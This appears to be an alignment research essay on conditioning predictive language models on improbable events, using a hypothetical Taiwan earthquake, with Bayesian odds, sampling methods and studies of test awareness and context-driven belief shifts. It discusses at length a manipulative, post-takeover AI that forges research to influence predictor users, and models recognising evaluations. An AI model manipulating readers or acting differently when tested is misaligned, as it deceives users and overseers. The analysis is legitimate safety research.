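Greater realism also made the tests drift from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, the score for how closely the tests followed the original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The cause was GPT-5.5's criticism, which took account of the test's purpose only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. The same could easily happen to the earthquake report, because the quickest way to make it more believable is to have the factories reopen after three weeks, and a filter based only on realism would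 favour that version.

Some of the suspicion comes from the subject, not its presentation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by its simulated surroundings. The first may be unavoidable, because there are many dangerous situations in which nobody currently uses these models. A model could reasonably suspect a test even if every detail were right. The long shutdown in the running example is suspicious in the same way, because it was already improbable before the user described it.

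Removing the suspicious subject isn't enough either. Ahlqvist and colleagues started their tests with the first messages of 50 real programming sessions, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still preferred the original session to the simulated one more than 80 per cent of the time, whichever single method the researchers used.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a way to measure how much suspicion the invented part adds. The method is to continue a real session as a test, then compare how often the original session and the continued one each pass for real against a separate set of real sessions. A third of the sessions in that set contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal the test. Someone writing about the earthquake could similarly take a collection of genuine news reports and measure how realistic a model rates it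 before and after adding the invented report.

### An AI that can produce any document

Even a predictor that does not detect that it is being prompted may explain the earthquake report in a way that more realistic documents cannot change. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes one such explanation, in which a manipulative AI arranges events in the predicted world to meet the user's condition. The AI knows that people elsewhere use predictors to copy research from imagined worlds, so it can influence them by controlling what the research contains.

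An AI that has already taken over can spare a thousand years to have humans produce fake research, and it might do so even in a world that looks perfectly real to it. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that it may suspect it is in a simulation, or may care about influencing worlds in which it doesn't exist.

If an AI trying to manipulate the predictor would meet any condition with a probability of about 1, then a condition with natural probability x raises the odds of manipulation by a factor of about 1/x.

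Suppose the predictor starts with odds of 99:1 in favour of a natural world, and the condition has a natural probability of 0.01. The odds fall to 0.99:1, or about even, so about half of the predictor's continuations would be predictions of what the manipulative AI would have written.

Better documents don't help, because the AI could have produced equally good ones. If the user adds a seismological bulletin, its likelihood ratio is 1, because a natural earthquake would have led to one and a competent manipulator would have supplied one. A novelist can forge only so much corroboration, but this AI is assumed to have no such limit. Only how improbable the condition was to begin with still matters.

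Hubinger and colleagues describe the result as a floor on how improbable a condition can be. If a condition is less probable than the existence of such an AI, the predictor will usually predict the AI's output instead. They take even small probabilities of this seriously because they think reading that output could be fatal.

### Would the AI know what to fake?

Adam Jermyn, whose own essays proposed many of these conditions, questioned the assumption in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. If the AI has to guess which condition the user will choose, it may guess wrong. Let N stand for a natural world, M for a manipulated one and C for the condition, which has probability x in a natural world and p in a manipulated one. Then

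P(N | C) / P(M | C) = [P(N) / P(M)] × x/p.

If p is 0.01 instead of 1, the condition from the example is equally probable in a manipulated world and a natural one, so the odds stay at 99:1. The table gives the odds of a natural world for other conditions, each starting from 99:1.

| Natural probability (x) | AI always meets the condition | AI meets it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.9:1 | 990:1 |
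| 1 in 100 | about 1:1 | 99:1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1:10 | 9.9:1 |

In the top row of the last column, the condition even counts as evidence against manipulation, because it is more common in natural worlds.

Jermyn suggested making p small on purpose. A user could list ten conditions that would each work and pick one at random, so an AI that knew the list could only guess which one was picked. He thought there might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push the imagined world's politics in a useful direction.

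Someone replying to his comment argued that this gains very little. Suppose there are four suitable events, at most one of which can happen, each with a natural probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, the AI has a 1/4 chance of having picked the same one, so x/p is (1/8)/(1/4), or 1/2. If the user instead asks for any one of the four, the natural probability is 1/2, the AI can certainly bring one about, and x/p is again 1/2. Picking at random is therefore no better than joining the possibilities with "or". Jermyn accepted the argument, although the person who made it admitted that it wasn't a proof and that more complicated cases might turn out differently.

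His original doubt still stands after this exchange. Lucassen and Hubinger's figure of 1 requires an AI that knows the users well, wants to influence them and controls whatever the condition mentions. For the Taiwan earthquake, the AI would have to cause a real earthquake, or deceive everyone who lives there and falsify the data from every seismological station in the region. If the predictor estimates that few AIs would succeed at this or even try, p could be far below 1. There is less reason for optimism about a condition such as "researchers publish a complete solution to AI alignment", because an AI would only need to write a paper and could easily foresee that people would ask for one.

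The exact wording of the prompt gives less protection than it might seem to. No AI could guess every word of the invented news report, but a natural earthquake would be just as unlikely to lead to a report with those exact words. The two small probabilities largely cancel, so the AI mainly has to get the improbable part right.

### Staying above the floor

All of these probabilities are the predictor's, not the user's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model with an advanced understanding of international politics that considers a major nuclear war extremely unlikely. A user who thinks such a war fairly probable might choose it as a safe condition and get the output of a manipulative AI instead. The user can reduce this danger for future events by first finding out what probability the model gives them. This is much harder for conditions that change the present or the past.

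The starting odds of 99:1 may also be too generous. By the time anyone has a predictor this capable, it may well assign a considerable probability to somebody else having already built a powerful AI. One way to improve the odds is to train a model only on older data and have it predict events up to the present. The odds then depend on how probable such an AI would have seemed at the data's cutoff date, but the model has learned from less text and can't be asked about the future. Lucassen and Hubinger mention removing from the training data whatever makes manipulative AI seem likely, but this too would make the model less capable.

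They also offer a rule for when a condition isn't worth using at all. The user should never accept a condition whose natural probability is below

(prior odds of a manipulative AI) × (odds of success by other means).

If the prior odds are 1:99 and another plan has an even chance of working, the limit is about 1 in 99. At that point, the imagined world is as likely to be manipulated as the other plan is to fail. A sensible user would stop well before the limit, because the rule is based on the optimistic assumption that research from a natural world always solves the problem.

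A second limit arises if the predictor suspects that its training data come from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues see no way to reduce this suspicion by choosing better conditions, because whatever the user asks for could also happen in a simulation, including a simulation of the past. They would prefer a predictor with a fixed, physical idea of its "camera", the process that collects its data. Even given an improbable prompt, such a model would consider only ways in which software in the actual world could have collected the data, not what a simulated camera might show.

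### Answering as if the condition held

If a model had that kind of camera, users might also not need to hide that they are prompting it. An engineer can tell an insurer what an earthquake in Taiwan would do to chip supplies, even though she knows there hasn't been one. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a predictor can similarly recognise that a user is asking for a prediction, and then output whatever would have followed if the text had really appeared in its training data.

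The alternative is a model that recognises the prompt and predicts the rest of the prompt. Both kinds of model produce the same text on ordinary documents, so a developer can't tell from low training error which one they have. It depends on which solution the training process favours, and Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain about this. They find the useful kind plausible, and they expect companies to work hard on the problem because hardly anyone would pay for a model that only continues their prompts.

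They also want a model that recognises its own writing to continue the engineering paper as though the earlier pages had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a model can recognise an artificial situation without its output suffering. Ahlqvist and colleagues observe that current models rarely seem to exploit their ability to recognise tests. Sutradhar and Roger trained models with a labelled field for assumed facts, and the models learned to use whatever fact the user put there. However, Williams and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 reasoned about being tested, this was more likely to affect its decisions in alignment tests than in simulated ordinary use. Also, an assistant that plays along with an artificial situation is not necessarily predicting anything.

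Answering as if the report had appeared in the training data sets aside the fact that this particular user typed it, but doesn't establish that the report is true. Novels appear in training data as well, so the plain news report still has odds of 1:50 against fiction, and the user still needs a tag or further documents. Collections of old prompts appear there too, unless the developer removes them. The manipulative AI also remains a possible explanation, because its documents would have reached the training data like any others. To rule out these explanations, the model would have to answer as if the earthquake had *happened*, and there is no way to tell a text predictor that.

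### Conditioning on facts

The "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025 is meant to separate whether a statement is true from whether somebody wrote it. Such a system could assign separate probabilities to an earthquake and to a newspaper report of it. In principle, a user could then have the system assume that the earthquake happened without forging the report.

Lucassen and Hubinger had raised a similar possibility, leaving open how much more useful a predictor would be with an "omniscient narrator" whose statements about the world are true. They wanted such a narrator mainly to specify things that leave few traces on the internet, such as what a world leader privately thinks.

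In the running example, a narrator would help considerably. Fiction, parody and prompting would no longer compete with the intended world, since none of them makes the earthquake real. Manipulation is harder to exclude, because an AI that closed the factories itself would satisfy the statement "chip production has stopped for years" just as well as an earthquake would. The odds would still shift towards such an AI by 1/x. But the user could add a statement that no manipulative AI exists. Hubinger and colleagues explain that they can never reduce the probability of one to zero because they have only observations to work with, a restriction that a narrator would remove.

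The difficulty is training a model to understand the narrator correctly. Training requires examples of statements marked as true, and people can mark only what they can judge. In the story of the diamond and the security camera, they would mark "the diamond is in the vault" as true whenever the picture showed a diamond. A model could learn from this that the mark means the diamond is there. It could equally well learn that the mark means the picture looks right to the people checking it, and then it would keep marking the statement as true after the thief put up his screen.

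## Reaching the surprising state by gradual steps

Without a reliable narrator, a user can lead the predictor to a surprising state only through text. One remaining option is to do this in stages, with each new piece of text reporting only a small change. For example, a three-year halt in Taiwan's chip production is hard to believe, but a strong earthquake is more believable, and a closure of a few days is almost expected after one.

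The stages can be *written steps*, which are intermediate events that the user writes into the prompt, or *sampled steps*, which are events that the predictor generates and the user chooses among to continue. The two kinds affect the odds quite differently.

### A month at a time

The proposal comes from Adam Jermyn's follow-up essay, which allows conditions only about the time after the training data end. He wanted thousands of years of human research from a world without dangerous AI, and thought a user might reach that world in three stages. First, some event delays advanced AI. Then society changes until people no longer want to build it. Finally, the long period of research can begin. As an example of the social change, he imagines a religion that sees dignity only in the fruits of human work and directs people's efforts towards exploring space.

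The first stage would give the user a few years to explore different futures. To be careful, Jermyn suggests starting with very mild conditions and moving perhaps one month at a time to look for a likely and entirely human path away from AI.

He insists on delaying AI first because a change in a whole society's values consists of many unlikely shifts that go together. If a powerful AI could exist by then, the most likely explanation for such a change is that the AI is manipulating everybody. An earthquake or an export ban on chip designs has more ordinary explanations.

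Some invented numbers show how much the delay can help. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a manipulative AI existing today, and 10 per cent to one appearing over the next few decades. Suppose also that such an AI would certainly bring about the change in values, which otherwise has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Conditioning only on the change then lowers the odds of a natural world from about 9:1 to 1:111.

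The user could first describe an earthquake that has a probability of 1 in 100 and, by stopping chip production, cuts the chance of a new AI to 0.1 per cent. The earthquake makes it somewhat more likely that an AI already existed and arranged it, but the odds in favour of a natural world are still about 90:1 before the change in values. After the change they fall to 1:11, which is ten times better than without the earthquake but still bad, so finding a likely path to the change also matters. If the user found a route by which the change had a probability of 1 in 10, the final odds would be about 9:1 with the earthquake and slightly below 1:1 without it.

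The order of events in the imagined world is what matters here. An ideal predictor processes the whole prompt before continuing it, so it reaches the same conclusion whichever event the user mentions first.

The delay also helps with a problem that grows as the history gets longer. People in the imagined future would probably use predictors too, perhaps including this one. A model that has to predict the effects of its own output may settle on predictions that come true because somebody reads them, which Jermyn considers very dangerous. The user could add the condition that nobody ever uses a predictor, but that is improbable, and the existence of a manipulative AI would be a good explanation for it. An early shortage of chips prevents people from using predictors for a much more ordinary reason.

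Mild conditions add up, however. Suppose that each month the user sets a condition that four out of five of the predictor's generated futures would meet. After two years, the path has a probability of 0.8²⁴, or about 1 in 210. Months in which the user accepts whatever the predictor generates don't lower this probability, so it makes sense to select only in the few months that matter.

### Steps the user writes

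Let S₁ to Sₖ be the steps and E the state the user wants. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole route:

P(S₁, …, Sₖ, E) = P(S₁) · P(S₂ | S₁) · … · P(E | S₁, …, Sₖ).

Every factor on the right can be fairly large, but their product cannot exceed P(E), because this route is only one of the ways E can come about.

Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that an earthquake closes the chip factories in a given period. If it does, there is a 1 in 20 chance that engineers find the foundations have shifted. If they find this, there is a 1 in 25 chance that the companies rebuild slowly on new sites, which keeps production stopped for three years. This sequence of events has a probability of 1 in 25,000. If the total probability of a three-year halt after an earthquake is 1 in 10,000, the sequence accounts for 40 per cent of it. A person may find the sequence easier to believe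 than a bare statement that an earthquake stopped production for three years, because none of its steps is shocking, but it is less than half as probable.

The same steps can still make fiction less likely. The invented news report on its own left the odds of a genuine report against fiction at 1:50. The route keeps 40 per cent of the genuine probability. Suppose that it keeps only 1 per cent of the fictional probability, because a thriller would usually go straight from the tremor to the crisis and seldom stop for an inspection of foundations and a decision about building sites. The odds become

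(1:50) × 0.40/0.01 = 0.8:1.

The predictor would now continue the text as news about 44 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. But a deceiver who can match any condition would supply this route as readily as any other, so the route multiplies the odds of a natural world by 0.40. Odds of 10:1 would fall to 4:1. Any added detail involves the same trade-off, but a route contains a lot of detail.

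Some steps don't lower the probability that the events are genuine. Factories can't be closed for three years without first being closed for a month, so reporting the one-month closure doesn't exclude any case where the three-year closure really happened. It still makes fiction a less likely explanation if most novelists would leave it out. Reporting the shifted foundations does lower the genuine probability, because it excludes cases where the power supply or a shortage of spare parts caused the delay.

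Writing out the steps also makes the text look more like an imaginary scenario, which a single report hardly suggests. Insurers, military planners and forecasters write month-by-month accounts of imaginary crises, in sober language and with careful reasons for every step. A dated chronicle that leads from an earthquake to a three-year halt looks much like these accounts. The user can reduce the resemblance by supplying separate documents from different dates, each written by someone who doesn't know what happens next. For example, a ministry statement from the first week might promise that most plants will reopen by the end of the month.

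A believable beginning doesn't commit the predictor to the genuine explanation, because later text can change what it infers about earlier events, as in the buried treasure example from Hubinger and colleagues. If the fourth report is outlandish, an ideal predictor can reinterpret the first three as the opening chapters of a novel. Each report multiplies the odds that the reports are genuine by its likelihood ratio given the earlier ones, and splitting the same evidence into smaller surprises doesn't change the product. Gradual steps make the condition more believable to such a predictor only if the extra text contains evidence for it.

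A user could specify only the three-year halt and leave out the route to it. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay on using predictors for alignment research, points out that a predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are. Asked for a lot of paperclips, it would describe someone buying them from a shop. It should likewise favour the most ordinary routes to the halt. The essay also warns that each added condition can move the imagined world further from what is normal for the model. But a user who leaves out the route doesn't find out which one the prediction assumes, and it might be a blockade.

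### Steps the predictor generates

Users can find a route to the desired state by sampling instead of inventing one themselves. The simplest method is to have the predictor continue today's news many times until a continuation contains that state. For a 1-in-10,000 state, this takes about 10,000 tries for each success. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that if an outcome is rare enough, an estimate from direct sampling will almost certainly be zero.

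*Multilevel splitting* takes much less computation. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for simulations of particles passing through material. Whenever a particle entered a more important region, they split it into two copies, gave each copy half the weight, and simulated the two independently. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues apply the idea to queues that rarely become very long, and analyse how much splitting works best.

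For the earthquake, the user would first choose a series of levels. Suppose the levels are that an earthquake stops production, that production is still stopped after a month, after a year, and after three years. Suppose also that each level has a probability of 1 in 10 once the history has reached the one before. The procedure is then:

1. Generate 100 continuations of the present. In about ten of them, an earthquake stops production.
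2. Continue each of these about ten times, making 100 again. In about ten, production is still stopped after a month.
3. Do the same with those ten until a year has passed.
4. Do it once more until three years have passed.

After 400 continuations, the user has about ten histories that reach the three-year halt, whereas 10,000 direct tries would produce about one. Multiplying the success rates at each level also estimates the state's probability as 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

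Glasserman and colleagues show that, in simple cases, each successful path should split into about 1/p new ones, where p is the probability of reaching the next level, so that on average one of them succeeds. With more splitting, the number of paths grows out of control, and with too little, the method loses its advantage over direct simulation. The levels must also be close together. According to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), the first level should be common enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples, and samples from each level should provide a starting point for the next. If the user generated only 10 continuations, each with a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the next level, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none succeeded.

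The ten final histories are less varied than ten direct successes would be. Many early paths die out, and with these numbers the final ten descend from only about four of the ten original earthquakes. If one of those four was badly written or subtly inconsistent, several of the final histories will have the same fault.

Glasserman and colleagues prove their results for processes that can enter each level in only a limited number of ways. But a history can reach "still closed after a month" in many ways, some much more promising than others. It is a waste to copy a history ten times if the government in it has already announced that the plants will reopen on Monday.

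### Splitting with language models

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) adapt this family of methods to language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They condition on a constraint on the output by extending many partial texts and repeatedly shifting computation towards the promising ones. They report that this takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard way of generating text that keeps several candidates at once. Their tasks, such as filling gaps and following rules of syntax, are much simpler than finding a path through three years of news.

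*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest match to the procedure above, a method for estimating how often a model produces rare harmful output. The program generates many responses at once, pausing at checkpoints to sort the unfinished ones into groups by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then continues about the same number of responses from each group, so it copies members of small, promising groups and drops some members of crowded, unpromising ones. The researchers can judge which responses are promising from the model's internal activity, without training another model.

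Each copy carries a share of its group's original probability, so the total stays the same. Every word comes from the original model. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased (correct on average) however the program forms the groups. Poor judgement of which histories look promising therefore makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate.

This isn't true of every such method. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the numbers inside small networks, where they can move smoothly towards the rare outcome. Their program has to assume how those numbers are usually distributed, and its estimate is wrong to the extent that the assumption is. In the earthquake example, the user would make the equivalent mistake by editing the generated histories between stages, because the final share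 of successes would then no longer measure the probability the predictor assigns to the halt.

Dorman and colleagues revise a whole text repeatedly. Their program cuts the text at some point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that favours the unusual property they are looking for. They used it to find out how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces text that is very difficult to read. A user could revise a three-year history in the same way, regenerating everything after a disappointing March. This can replace an early event that splitting would have copied into every later history.

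### What sampling changes and what it leaves alone

Splitting takes less computation, but the state it finds is exactly as improbable as before. The 390 other continuations that failed make no difference once the user puts one of the ten histories in a prompt. If an AI that always arranges the condition is a possible explanation, each of the four stages multiplies the odds of a natural world by 1/10. Together, the stages multiply those odds by 1/10,000, the same factor as asking for the three-year halt outright.

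Selecting continuations that prolong the closure can also favour fiction. Suppose the odds of news to fiction start at 1,000:1 because the first documents are real. At each stage, 1 in 10 news continuations prolongs the closure, but half of the fictional ones do, because situations in stories tend to get worse before they improve. Each selection then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so after four stages they fall to 1.6:1.

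The user can counter this by checking the text for signs of fiction between stages, though no such check would work on a competent deceiver. If the check removes four out of five fictional continuations and no genuine ones, only 1 in 10 fictional continuations survives each stage, and the odds stay at 1,000:1.

Sampling histories also gives a better route to the surprising state. A user who writes the steps may easily choose a route that accounts for 1 per cent of the state's probability, because it was the first to come to mind. Sampled histories appear in proportion to their probability, so the most common route among them is probably a good one. They also draw on what the predictor has learned about inspections, insurance and building permits. But they consist largely of the predictor's own writing, so they may accumulate clues that an AI is the author.

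A sensible compromise is to sample many histories, note the events most of them share, and write short documents about those events.

### One run or several

A user who needs two improbable things can ask for both in one imagined world or for each in a separate one. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares these options for a plan with two steps, both of which must succeed. Lucassen and Hubinger let n be the probability that the predictor assigns to a natural world before any condition, and let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that each step succeeds in a natural world. They assume that a manipulative AI would always make the condition true, that its output would ruin the plan, and that output from a natural world would always be useful.

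For a single step with probability x, the chance that the output comes from a natural world is therefore

nx / (nx + 1 − n).

The numerator covers natural worlds that meet the condition, and the 1 − n in the denominator covers manipulated worlds, all of which meet it. The table applies the formula to two steps, with n = 0.99. "Carry out" means attempting the step in the real world.

| Approach | Chance of success | Steps of 0.1 and 0.1 | Steps of 0.9 and 0.1 |
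|---|---|---|---|
| One run for both | nx₁x₂ / (nx₁x₂ + 1 − n) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A separate run for each | [nx₁ / (nx₁ + 1 − n)] × [nx₂ / (nx₂ + 1 − n)] | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Run for step 1, carry out step 2 | [nx₁ / (nx₁ + 1 − n)] × x₂ | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Carry out step 1, run for step 2 | x₁ × [nx₂ / (nx₂ + 1 − n)] | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Carry out both | x₁x₂ | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With two hard steps, separate runs are clearly best. The joint run requires a 1-in-100 coincidence, about as improbable as the manipulative AI, so half its output comes from manipulated worlds. Each separate run requires only a 1-in-10 event, so its output comes from a natural world 91 per cent of the time.

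Splitting the plan gains nothing when one step is easy. Rearranging the first two formulas shows that separate runs are better when x₁ + x₂ + (1 − n)/n is less than 1. Two steps of 0.1 easily meet this condition. Steps of 0.9 and 0.1 narrowly miss it, and the joint run is better by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The formulas assume that success in one step doesn't change the chance of success in the other. If the second step nearly always succeeds when the first does, the joint probability is close to 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the joint run succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. If success in one step makes success in the other less likely, the joint run succeeds less often than the table shows.

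Multiplying the two results also treats the runs as independent. They are independent given the probability the predictor assigns to a manipulative AI, but the user doesn't know that probability. Both runs are safe if it is tiny and dangerous if it is large. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that this correlation helps the user, since one bad run is enough to ruin everything and it is therefore better for bad runs to coincide. They add that a manipulative AI could weaken the correlation by hiding from the internet, because the predictor would then be less certain either way.

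Separate runs work only when the user can copy out the results and combine them. For example, the user might take a paper on making better use of old chip factories from one run and a paper on software that needs fewer chips from another. The earthquake and the long delay can't be split between runs, because the delay has to happen in the same world as the earthquake.

### Feeding one run into the next

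Because research often has to happen in sequence, a user may be tempted to combine the two approaches by giving the second run the results of the first. For example, the user might put five years of predicted work in a new prompt as though it already existed, and ask for the next five years.

Including the first run's result in the second prompt loses the gain from separate runs. Suppose there are two steps that each have a probability of 0.1. The first run has a 0.91 chance of coming from a natural world. In the second run, the predictor has to account for both the first result and the second condition, so the chance of a natural world is only 0.50. The chance that both runs succeed is 0.91 × 0.50, or about 0.45, which is worse than asking for everything in one run.

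Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the first result is no more surprising at the start of the second history than it was at the end of the first. Five years of research suddenly appearing today would be much more surprising than the same research existing five years from now, and Jermyn thinks it would almost guarantee that a powerful AI was involved. If the probability of this sudden appearance is 1 in 1,000, the chance that both runs are natural falls below 1 per cent. Lucassen and Hubinger note that the starting condition rapidly becomes less probable as the user adds runs, and they leave open how to link runs safely.

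Jermyn's essay contains a milder way to learn from one run before starting another. The user asks for a research note dated five years ahead and titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". If the note recommends a neglected topic, the user can condition the next run on researchers spending more time on it. The second prompt leaves out the first note and contains only a modest change in priorities, which needs no special explanation. The same method would work for the earthquake. A first run might show that a shortage of one kind of machine caused most of the delay, and the user could ask for research on that machine in the next.

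Long runs carry the risk that someone in the imagined world will build a manipulative AI along the way, even if the initial condition was ordinary. Lucassen and Hubinger say that ten years of history might be fine, but that somebody would very probably build one within a thousand. They suggest dividing long projects so that each run does as much work as possible before that risk begins to rise.

### What long contexts do to real models

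For an ideal predictor, then, gradual steps help only through the evidence they contain, the routes they reveal and the separate runs they allow. Real models might respond more strongly to a slow build-up than Bayes' rule implies they should, or fail to take all of it into account.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence accumulates in a prompt. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant. The prompts contained up to 128 questions asking whether the model would say a certain thing, with answers that fitted a particular character, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers then recorded how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. Their formula for the odds of the character against the model's usual behaviour after N examples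 is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the starting point, γ the strength of the evidence and α the rate at which further examples lose force. If α were 0, every example would count in full. In practice, later examples counted for less.

As a result, a model needs disproportionately many examples to overcome very low prior odds. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model needs 16 examples to overcome prior odds of 1:100. It then needs 64 examples to overcome odds of 1:10,000, whereas 32 would be enough if later examples counted as much as earlier ones. An ideal reader would also discount examples that come from the same source, so the discount doesn't by itself show that the model departs from Bayes' rule.

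Bigelow and colleagues found that behaviour changed slowly at first, then quickly around the point where the odds were even, and then levelled off. Their predictions of where this crossover would come had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values. If written steps work in a similar way, a user could add several reports about the closed factories with almost no effect, and then find that one more turns most of the continuations into news. A user who tested the series partway through, before that shift, would think the method was useless.

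However, all the examples in these prompts supported the same conclusion in the same way, whereas a gradual route needs different events, each believable after the last. The models also chose between fixed answers, and the researchers fitted their formula to average responses, which it matched better than individual ones.

Longer and more natural reading material also changes models' answers, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six assistants to support or oppose statements on 51 political questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics. The assistants answered again after either reading long texts by or about political and historical figures or researching the same topics on the web.

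| Model | Answers changed after reading | Answers changed after research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Geng and colleagues attribute the smaller effect of research partly to the software, which collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. If that's right, a user should supply the full reports from each stage of the closure rather than condense them into a timeline.

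The researchers gave four of the models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of text. Answers generally kept shifting as the models read more of the conservative books, but with progressive books they shifted either early or hardly at all. The models mostly leaned progressive to begin with, so their answers had more room to move in the conservative direction.

To test whether the models were responding to arguments, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question, but the shifts persisted. After reading three conservative texts with between 10 and 200 relevant sentences missing, Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90 per cent of its answers on ten questions. Giving a model only the relevant sentences didn't reliably produce the same shift. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the material mattered more than specific information. Their method could have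 missed relevant sentences that used different words, but if the models were responding to evidence in the ordinary way, removing as many as 200 sentences should have weakened the shifts.

This gives some hope that gradual steps work on current models, but also a reason to distrust them. A long series of sober reports might lead a model to continue soberly, even if the reports contain little evidence for a three-year halt. But a model that responds to general framing might keep the tone of a disaster and leave out its consequences, for example by writing grave engineering papers that assume chips are plentiful. A user can separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the framing by replacing the intermediate reports with unrelated news of the same length and style. If the continuations are just as good, the steps themselves contributed nothing.

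A model's stated beliefs are also a poor measure of its actions. Geng and colleagues gave the assistants tasks in which the choice of action implied a political position. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0 per cent of its stated answers but 25.6 per cent of its actions, while GPT-5 changed its answers slightly more often than its actions.

### When to stop

The safest way to be gradual is to make the condition stronger from one run to the next, with a fresh prompt each time. The user starts with no condition, then tries closures of six months, one year and three years, and compares what the predictor writes.

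Starting with the mild conditions adds little danger. If the odds are 99:1 in favour of a natural world, as before, and an AI would meet any condition, the chance of reading the AI's output is about 2 per cent for a condition with a natural probability of 1 in 2, 9 per cent for 1 in 10 and 50 per cent for 1 in 100. Trying both of the first two conditions is far less risky than trying the last, and we may then find that the last is unnecessary.

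Useful results also make further runs harder to justify. Lucassen and Hubinger's lower limit on a condition's probability rises with the odds of succeeding by other means, which include stopping and using what the earlier runs have produced. If the first results raise those odds from even to 4:1, the limit in this example rises from about 1 in 99 to about 1 in 25, and at 9:1 it is 1 in 11. As the work goes well, the user should therefore accept only milder and milder conditions, and eventually none.

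Each comparison needs enough samples to distinguish a real improvement from luck, and the user should judge the papers' content as well as their style. If a longer closure produces more fiction, it is too long for that prompt, and the user can return to the previous length. The user should also be suspicious of a sudden leap in quality under a very improbable condition, because a manipulative AI would have good reason to supply impressive work. Most often, the improvement will probably fade as the closure gets longer. If the papers from a three-year closure are no more useful than those from a one-year closure, the user should keep the one-year version and not try ten years.
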